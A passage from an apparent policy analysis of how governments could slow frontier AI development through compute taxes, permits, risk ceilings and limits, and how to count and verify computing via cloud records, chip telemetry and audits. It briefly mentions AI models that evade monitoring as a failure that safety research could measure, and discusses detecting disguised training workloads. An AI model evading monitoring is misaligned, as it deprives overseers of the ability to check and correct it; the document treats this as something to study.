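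The idea behind Christoph's risk-weighted permits is to make computing cheaper for the more careful lab. In the model, this reliably helps only if that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the labs differ only a little, the rival may cut more safety work to keep up than the careful lab adds. One advantage of Christoph's weights over a simple subsidy is that a lab could lower its weight by improving its safeguards.

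### The contest for leadership

Jensen and colleagues leave out time, which matters most to people who want to slow AI down, but Gan's model includes it. The model covers what he calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing to put into capability research. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

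Racing labs put 50 percent of their computing into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same share for every lab to maximize their combined payoff. Under that rule, the share falls to 0.06 percent, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 5.8 percent. If the rule also made every lab spend 25 percent of its computing on safety research instead of 5 percent, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

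The difference comes from how much one more month of delay must reduce total risk before a lab accepts it. Gan calculates total risk by adding up the monthly risks over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points: the same 0.25, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and 7.5 because waiting lowers its chance of winning.

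The contest therefore supplies about 94 percent of the extra incentive to race. That figure is less informative than it looks because Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose a 50 percent share. The contest's effect on risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it when labs already count all the danger they add closes only 39 percent.

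These inputs are judgments about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are highly uncertain about both. Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25 percent risk. The common rule then allows a research share of 0.72 percent and reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 44 percent of the gap in this case, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent in the main case. If racing carries a risk below about 12 percent, labs do not choose a 50 percent share however strong the contest is, so the model cannot reproduce the race.

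With fewer labs, the takeoff period is longer and the risk is lower. With two labs instead of three, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent. With four, it lasts less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. A flat license fee that drove out the weakest of three labs might therefore slow the other two, even though the fee itself would have little effect on them. Gan does not discuss fees, and a government might reasonably prefer not to slow AI by creating a duopoly.

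Voluntary restraint does much less than a binding rule. If one lab alone adopted the 0.06 percent share for capability research, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. In Gan's model, the White House accord does nothing to slow the race, though its audits might lead labs to do more safety research. But if all three labs raised their safety share to 25 percent, they would also raise their capability share to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent.

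### A tax equal to the expected harm

Gan's labs do not pay for computing, so his paper does not say what a tax would do. His equations do allow some inferences.

A lab's chance of winning depends on how far ahead of its rivals it finishes, so a tax on all computing that delayed every lab equally would leave each as eager to overtake the others. The tax would still lengthen the takeoff period, from 18 months to about 22 if doubling the price of compute led labs to halve their research computing.

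A tax equal to expected harm could do more. The government would charge each lab for the losses its speed is expected to cause the other two, and raise the charge as the danger grows, so each lab would take into account all the danger it adds. Gan calculates what labs would do in that position, though he does not describe it as a tax. The table compares this case with his other results. The takeoff period for the harm tax comes from his formula for arrival dates.

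| Policy | Share of computing in capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Tax that halves research computing | 25 percent | 22 months | 66 percent |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Tax equal to the expected harm to other labs | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
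| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 5.8 percent |

The harm tax cuts the risk by more than half but leaves it almost six times as high as under the common rule. The tax doesn't change the prize, which still rewards each lab for overtaking the others. To match the common rule, the government would also have to tax away that reward, which is worth about 2.5 percent of a lab's expected value for each month the lab saves. The harm tax does better in the 25 percent case, where it reduces the risk to about 8 percent, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule.

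A fixed rate would be much weaker if the government followed Pigou's principle and set it equal to the harm done at the common rule's slow pace. At that pace, a lab that finished a month earlier would harm the other two by only about 0.17 percent of one lab's value. For labs in a full race, such a charge would offset little of the 2.5 percent reward.

So far the tax covers only losses to the labs, because Gan leaves out losses to everyone else. If the public's loss were ten times the combined value of the three labs, a tax on all the expected harm would slow them to the pace of the common rule, despite the prize. A government that feared mass deaths would estimate a much larger loss. The contest is a strong argument against a modest tax, but a weaker one against a tax on all the expected harm. However, labs may be unable to pay the larger tax. It would then work as a ban, and the government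 might as well write the limit into law.

### Limits on shares of compute or on risk

The AI Futures Project would set limits directly. It lists taxes as a possible method but does not develop the idea. It would begin with the simplest of its four options and move to better ones as the government learned to enforce them. It recommends choosing only one of the second and third options.

- A temporary pause would make companies use all their computing for outside customers. The government could impose it quickly, but companies might stockpile training data for later and would keep learning to run models more cheaply.
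- With minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it to improve its models would be helping its competitors. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent while regulators tested the publication rules.
- A model lag would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would probably get each model before it began speeding up research, and the rule would bite hardest when progress was fastest.
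- A risk ceiling would limit each company to, for example, a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees. Three companies at that limit for 18 months would add up to a risk of about 42 percent.

One percent is a very high risk for a safety rule to allow. The group compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. It chose 1 percent because it thinks a country acting alone could reduce the risk only to about 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

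Minimum shares have a clear advantage over a tax for slowing a race. A lab that expects to win an enormous prize will pay a high price for computing, but it cannot pay to exceed its 5 percent limit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites the accounts of one frontier lab, which spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on something other than serving paying customers. That lab would have to more than double the share its customers receive.

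A limit set as a fixed share of a company's computing also loosens as that computing grows. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 5 percent of it is four times as much after a year. The company could also buy more chips to do more research within the same share, which a tax on each unit of computing would discourage. The AI Futures Project adds that fixed shares provide most of the extra time early on, when models are weaker, although time is more valuable near the end.

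It considers a risk ceiling the best option if the government can run it well. A ceiling would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the risk estimates, like Christoph's risk weights, would be open to lobbying by companies and abuse by officials. A rule on shares would be harder to abuse because the same percentages would apply to everyone.

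### Certain dates or certain risk

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares these options when nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. The amount matters because a dangerous model in use can cause a catastrophe in any month. Slowing down means spending more months at each stage, which adds risk unless the extra safety research offsets it.

Under fixed shares, development finishes on the same date regardless of how well safety research goes. In Gan's version, the minimum shares leave 7.7 percent for capability research and delay the end of the takeoff period from month 18 to month 30. If safety research achieved nothing, this delay would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. The model lag would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late, when models are most dangerous.

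A risk ceiling limits the danger in each month but leaves the length of the delay uncertain. One ceiling would delay development by a year if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes. The same ceiling would delay it by 25 months if the research were half as productive, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so the US government might abandon the ceiling long before the longer delays ended.

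A fixed tax would leave both the delay and the risk uncertain, although Gan does not consider one. Both would depend on how labs responded to the price, and the risk would also depend on how well safety research worked.

Gan finds that a government could guarantee both his monthly ceiling and a delay of at most a year only if it knew that safety research was at least 57 percent as productive as he assumes. At 69 percent, he can describe a policy that works, in which the labs would spend the first year entirely on safety research and customers would get no service until month 30. The remaining risk would be 8 percent.

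The effects of all these rules also depend on what other countries do. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a foreign rival that keeps racing. A risk ceiling or a model lag in the leading country then lowers the risk from that country's own labs but raises the risk for the world. A tax that slowed only the leader would probably have the same problem.

### Rules for a government that knows less than the labs

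In these models, labs understand the danger they are creating, whereas real developers learn about it during development and may not tell the government what they find.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the rule that performs best in the worst case, when the government cannot predict what a developer will learn. Its answer is a fixed fee to take part, no tax on each further unit of development, and a hard limit. Without a tax on further units, the developer can respond fully to what it learns. The developer is keener to continue than the government is, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the government would want it to stop too.

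The hard limit guards against a developer that stays just optimistic enough to continue when the government, knowing the same facts, would stop. This could easily happen with rare disasters, because every month without one makes the developer more confident. If the only safeguard is a flat tax per unit, there is no limit to how bad the worst outcome can be. A tax whose rate rises steeply enough with the number of units protects against this.

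This is equivalent to a hybrid of a license fee and a hard cap. It is a reason against adding a tax below the cap, since the tax could make a developer stop too early. But the model has only one developer, so it leaves out any effect the tax might have in slowing a race.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by the same two economists, assumes that the developer can learn from waiting as well as from building. The rule with the best worst-case outcome is then an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as the government learns more. For example, a government might let training runs double in size this year, then allow a smaller increase next year if tests revealed a dangerous ability. Other rules do equally well in the worst case, but the adaptive limit is the only one that the government would never have reason to replace later. Calero's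 slowly rising cap is similar, though the economists' solution does not include his tax.

Kang, whose worst-case argument for a plain limit was discussed under price ceilings, uses vaccines to illustrate the weakness of prices. A subsidy persuades people who were already close to getting vaccinated. If the remaining people are the ones who spread the disease, the subsidy does almost nothing to stop it. A compute tax could fail in the same way by discouraging the labs that value training least, while the most dangerous lab pays and continues. There is some reason to fear this in a race, because a lab that skips safety work can use more of its compute to try to win.

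*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer that is more optimistic than the government. Suppose the government thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, and the developer thinks the chance is 1 percent. If the developer must pay for any harm afterward, it expects to pay $10 million and behaves as if the danger were a tenth of what the government believes.

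Charging the $100 million in advance is better but does not solve the problem. The developer still expects any trial of the model to go well, so it wants to try the model on more people than the government would. The government could adjust the tax to correct for this if it knew the developer's beliefs, but the developer has a reason to misreport them to lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the government either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the model based on the trial's results.

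Their argument weakens the case for a compute tax less than the case for liability, because a developer owes the tax whatever it believes about the danger. But their alternative is much closer to a license than to a tax. It also relies on the developer being able to withdraw the model after a bad trial, and withdrawal would not help if someone had stolen the model or if training itself had caused the harm.

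Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Kang, judge a policy only by its worst case. This standard favors a rule that prevents extremes, which explains part of the case for limits in these papers. Someone who cared about the average outcome could still prefer a tax if most of the worst cases were very unlikely.

### Measuring how labs respond

The most useful missing estimate is how much labs change their R&D computing when the price of compute changes. If a 50 percent price increase led labs to cut their R&D computing by a third, the earlier tax examples would be about right. If they cut it by 5 percent, the tax would mostly raise money.

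To measure how the price of compute affects its use, researchers need price changes unrelated to demand for AI, such as those caused by a fire at a chip factory or a jump in one region's electricity prices. Comparing prices with use from year to year would give the wrong answer, because an AI boom raises both. Researchers should also separate increases that hit every lab from increases that hit only one, because a lab may cut back if its rivals' costs rise too, but borrow to keep training if only its own costs rise.

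Governments could require labs to report each quarter what they pay for computing and how much of it they use for customers, safety research and capability research. These reports would show whether labs respond to higher prices by cutting safety research first. To measure θ, researchers would need to test separately how much harder it is to make stronger models safe.

Data on how quickly customers switch to better models could test Gan's assumption about the prize. His main case implies that a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times the usual odds of beating a given rival. If customers switch quickly, a head start may be worth less than that, and a tax equal to expected harm would come closer to the common rule. Gan also assumes that a lab with a quarter of the research computing makes progress half as fast. Developers could test this by giving similar research teams different amounts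 of computing.

The productivity of safety research is the hardest number to measure, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Gan considers it the most important number for anyone promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline. Researchers could instead measure how much a year of safety work reduces lesser failures, such as models that evade monitoring, and whether the same methods still work on the next generation of models. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, which would let researchers collect this evidence before the government had to choose a stricter rule.

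## Which computing should be counted

A government has to decide which computing to count before it can set a price or a limit. Mowshowitz would tax large training runs, Calero would tax and cap R&D compute, and Bornstein and Bedi would cap only inference. The tax that Albrecht criticizes would fall on chips.

| What to count | What it captures | Who can measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
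| Final training runs | The runs that produce released models | The developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the run | Experiments, unreleased models, computing used to answer questions |
| R&D compute | All of a company's work on better models, including failures | Mainly the developer, from its internal records | Research that the company reports as something else |
| Inference | How heavily people use finished models | The developer and its cloud provider, from usage and billing records | Nearly all training |
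| Chips | Capacity for every use | Chipmakers, owners and inspectors | What the chips are doing |

Chips are the easiest to count, but most AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A chip tax would therefore fall largely on other companies. It might also have little effect on frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. When chips are scarce, rents are already about as high as customers will pay, so the chips' owners would have to absorb much of the tax.

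A charge on inference has a drawback for a government worried about training, because it would give developers a reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

### What a tax on final runs leaves out

Calero's figure that final runs are about a tenth of R&D compute comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, March 2026) and covers only OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and the final runs behind its released models accounted for 9.6 percent of it. Denain and Wu also estimated shares of 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

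The $5 billion is Epoch AI's estimate, based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the research as $2 billion. Assuming three years instead would lower the share of final runs to about 8 percent, so the conclusion does not depend much on this guess.

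A 50 percent tax on those final runs would have raised about $240 million. It would have left $4.5 billion of R&D compute and $1.8 billion of inference untaxed, and the average rate on R&D compute would have been under 5 percent. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted still more. Epoch AI's high estimate for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models that year, is 5×10^25 FLOP.

These shares measure dollars, not FLOP, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. If experiments performed half as many operations per dollar as final runs, final runs would make up about 18 percent of OpenAI's R&D operations. A tax per FLOP on final runs would still miss more than four-fifths of R&D operations, including most of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

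The proportions also change from year to year. Epoch AI's figures imply that nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's computing went to R&D in 2024, but only about half in 2025. If final runs were still a tenth of R&D, they would have been about 5 percent of all the computing the company used in 2025.

### Capability from outside pretraining

Pretraining compute used to be a convenient measure for regulators because a model's performance rose fairly predictably with the data and computing used to train it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that this was ending. Developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs and were running short of text. One estimate put the world's stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, while leading models already used around 15 trillion.

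Developers found other ways to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, so it looks like inference. A developer can also have an existing model write artificial training examples, called synthetic data, for the next one. It can also let a finished model work longer on each answer, which uses computing only after training.

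Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 6×10^25 for reinforcement learning and 4×10^25 for synthetic data. The total is 1.8×10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 that counts only pretraining would not cover the model. The total also leaves out the computing used to generate each answer, which depends on settings the developer can change after release.

A newer model may therefore owe less tax than the one before it. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5 as an exception. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return with GPT-6, so pretraining is still relevant as a measure, but it is a poor one to use alone.

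Brundage and colleagues, who share this concern, instead define frontier AI as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition works for deciding whom to audit, but a tax or a permit needs a quantity to multiply by a price.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would still measure a quantity but count much more toward it. They include discarded versions of a model, the generation of data, and the training of any larger "teacher" model whose outputs went into it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million without including the teacher. They would exclude models and data that a developer downloads free from others, because the original cost is often impossible to trace. Material that the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months would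 still count.

Some groups want a narrower count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded versions. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for the EU to stop counting synthetic data, partly because developers are unlikely to use the whole of a generated dataset in the final run. This is a reasonable objection to a count for each model, but a weaker one to a count for each company, which would include the unused data anyway as part of the company's research.

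### Moving work to an exempt category

If a law charges for some computing and exempts the rest, companies can save money by relabeling what they do. At a permit price of $40 million per 10^26 FLOP, a lab saves $40 million for every 10^26 FLOP of research it reports as serving customers. Some relabeling is false reporting, but much of it would exploit real ambiguity. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as product development.

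Calero suggests a rough check on the boundary between research and inference. The regulator would subtract a company's inference from its total computing and compare the remainder with the R&D the company reports. This would expose research the company had left out of its accounts but, as he acknowledges, not research it had reported as inference.

The AI Futures Project points out that research computing could also be recorded as service to a customer if another company generated training data with a lab's model and sent it back to the lab. It proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

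Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering illegal images from training data, if the developer provides a justification that auditors can check. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw this line, because most research mixes safety with capability and companies understand the research better than the regulator does. It would therefore require labs to publish the safety work that counts toward the minimum share it proposes. Auditors with full access to the records could let a lab withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design, but would make sure that the lab published any gains in capability.

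Requiring publication can also hurt safety, because a lab may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, making the results less relevant to its most advanced models.

The publication rule would also work differently as a tax exemption than as part of a minimum share. At the earlier tax of $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP, an exemption is worth $70 million per 10^26 FLOP. A lab would publish capability research whenever keeping it secret was worth less than the exemption, so the government would lose the tax and competitors would get the results. A higher tax would lead the lab to publish more of this research. A cap on the exempt computing each company may claim would limit the problem.

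### What a meter can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines what cloud providers could tell a regulator. Providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing, and these records are hard for customers to alter. They also monitor electricity use and traffic between machines, and some track how busy each chip is. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code or data.

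A provider can estimate a customer's total computing from the speed of the chips, the rental time and an assumed rate of use. This total is an upper limit on the size of any single run the customer did with that provider, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was doing. Identifying what the computing was used for is harder. Heim and coauthors cited software that classified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, but thought the error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

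Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later got better results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, identifying training with 98.2 percent accuracy from basic chip readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They did not need access to code or data, but assumed nobody could tamper with the readings. Accuracy was lower for the hardest disguised workloads.

Even a small error rate in classifying computing can matter at the scale of a leading lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips could perform about 2.2×10^28 FLOP in a year. If 1.8 percent of that were misclassified, it would amount to about 4×10^26 FLOP, or four training runs at the 10^26 threshold.

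The same mistake would matter little under a tax on all R&D compute. If the lab used half the chips for research, it would owe about $7.7 billion a year at $0.70 per 10^18 FLOP, and the mistake would change the bill by about $280 million, or less than 4 percent. This is a practical argument for basing a tax or permits on total R&D compute. A license can still apply to individual runs, because its conditions concern a particular model.

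Better software may not solve the problem for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor and control inference and finds that commercial platforms already offer many of the tools. But the tools' coverage gets worse when a company resists or runs models on its own machines, and verification is the main obstacle in all four governance scenarios the paper considers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and says that inspectors can verify, now or soon, both the amount of computing and how it is divided between training and inference. The claim about the amount looks much safer than the claim about the division.

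Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, so a regulator that relied on cloud providers would be asking these companies to report on themselves. An alternative is to build a meter into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious device that could prove how much computing went into a particular model, but the design is still at an early stage.

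### Three laws and one lab

A hybrid adds a further difficulty, because each of its instruments may define computing differently. Suppose a government has three laws, and let one unit again be 10^26 FLOP:

- A chip tax works out at $10 million for each unit of computing.
- A license covers pretraining runs above one unit and costs $20 million for every unit in the run.
- Permits cover pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, and trade at $30 million. Published safety research is exempt, and so is any running of a finished model.

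The table shows what Lab A pays in a year, in millions of dollars.

| Work | Units | Chip tax per unit | License per unit | Permit per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Experiments | 4 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 160 |
| Synthetic data | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Published safety research | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
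| Serving customers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All work | 19 | | | | 400 |

Lab A pays $60 million for a unit of pretraining and $10 million for a unit of synthetic data, although both help to produce the same model. The lab needs no permit to generate the data because it does so by running a finished model.

Suppose Lab A can replace half a unit of pretraining with half a unit of synthetic data and get an equally capable model. Its run shrinks to one unit and no longer needs a license. The lab saves $45 million, and the government can no longer require security and testing for that run. If a contractor abroad generates all the data, the lab also avoids the chip tax on it.

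Developers pay the chip tax, the permit price and the license fee on pretraining, but only the license fee adds to their total cost. A tax under a tradable cap lowers the permit price, and here the chip tax has lowered it from $40 million to $30 million. If the government used a fixed R&D tax of $40 million instead of permits, nothing would offset the chip tax, and every experiment would cost $50 million per unit.

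The EU's reporting rule is sensible, but using it for a tax could mean taxing the same computing repeatedly. When a developer distills a large model into a smaller one, the count for the small model includes the computing used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This prevents a capable small model from escaping the rules. A developer might train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and distill it into three others, using 10^24 FLOP for each. If the earlier whole-run tax used the EU's count, the developer would owe $140 million for the original and another $422 million for the three small models, whose new computing cost about $4 million. Sammet and Wale's subtraction would prevent this repeated taxation if it also applied to distilled models.

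The same guidelines also leave a gap when one company modifies another's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modifying company generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, a company could add more than 6×10^25 FLOP without exceeding that threshold. A tax that used the same rule would exempt up to about $47 million in tax liability.

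### One meter or several

The government could avoid many of these conflicts with a single shared meter. It would record each unit of computing once, with a label for its use, and agencies would use that record to apply all three laws. The categories would have to add up to the total computing measured on the chips, so Lab A could not report its synthetic data as research to one agency and customer service to another. Legislators could also see the combined charge on each kind of work before setting the rates.

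But a wrong label would then affect every charge, and one agency would hold a detailed account of each lab's plans. Comparing separate meters can reveal mistakes. Casper and colleagues recommend independent thresholds for cost and computing partly for this reason. Data that people write is expensive but takes almost no computing, while synthetic data can be cheap and require a lot of computing. When a developer buys a service from another company, it may know the price but not how many FLOP were used.

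The best arrangement is probably a shared record of computing that auditors check against separate records of spending and electricity use. Each law could still charge for different categories of computing, but all the laws would use the same definitions.

The AI Futures Project recommends that governments test ways of verifying how labs divide their computing before enforcing any limits. A pilot should first show that the categories add up to the total, including chips that a lab rents from several providers or uses abroad. Two teams of auditors should then separately label the same month of records. If they disagreed about a tenth of the six units for which Lab A needs permits, $18 million a year would depend on which team the government sent. Most of the test cases should come from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are the hardest to classify.

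The pilot should also include some deliberately mislabeled work, without telling the auditors which. If they found half of it, the penalty for false reporting would have to exceed twice the charge a company avoided to make false reporting unprofitable. The meter would have to do all this without noticeably slowing the chips or exposing customers' data.

Labs have little reason to mislabel their work in a trial without charges, so success there would be weak evidence that they would label it accurately when they have to pay. A small charge, perhaps 1 percent of the cost of R&D compute, would show whether they start to report less computing for research and more for serving customers.
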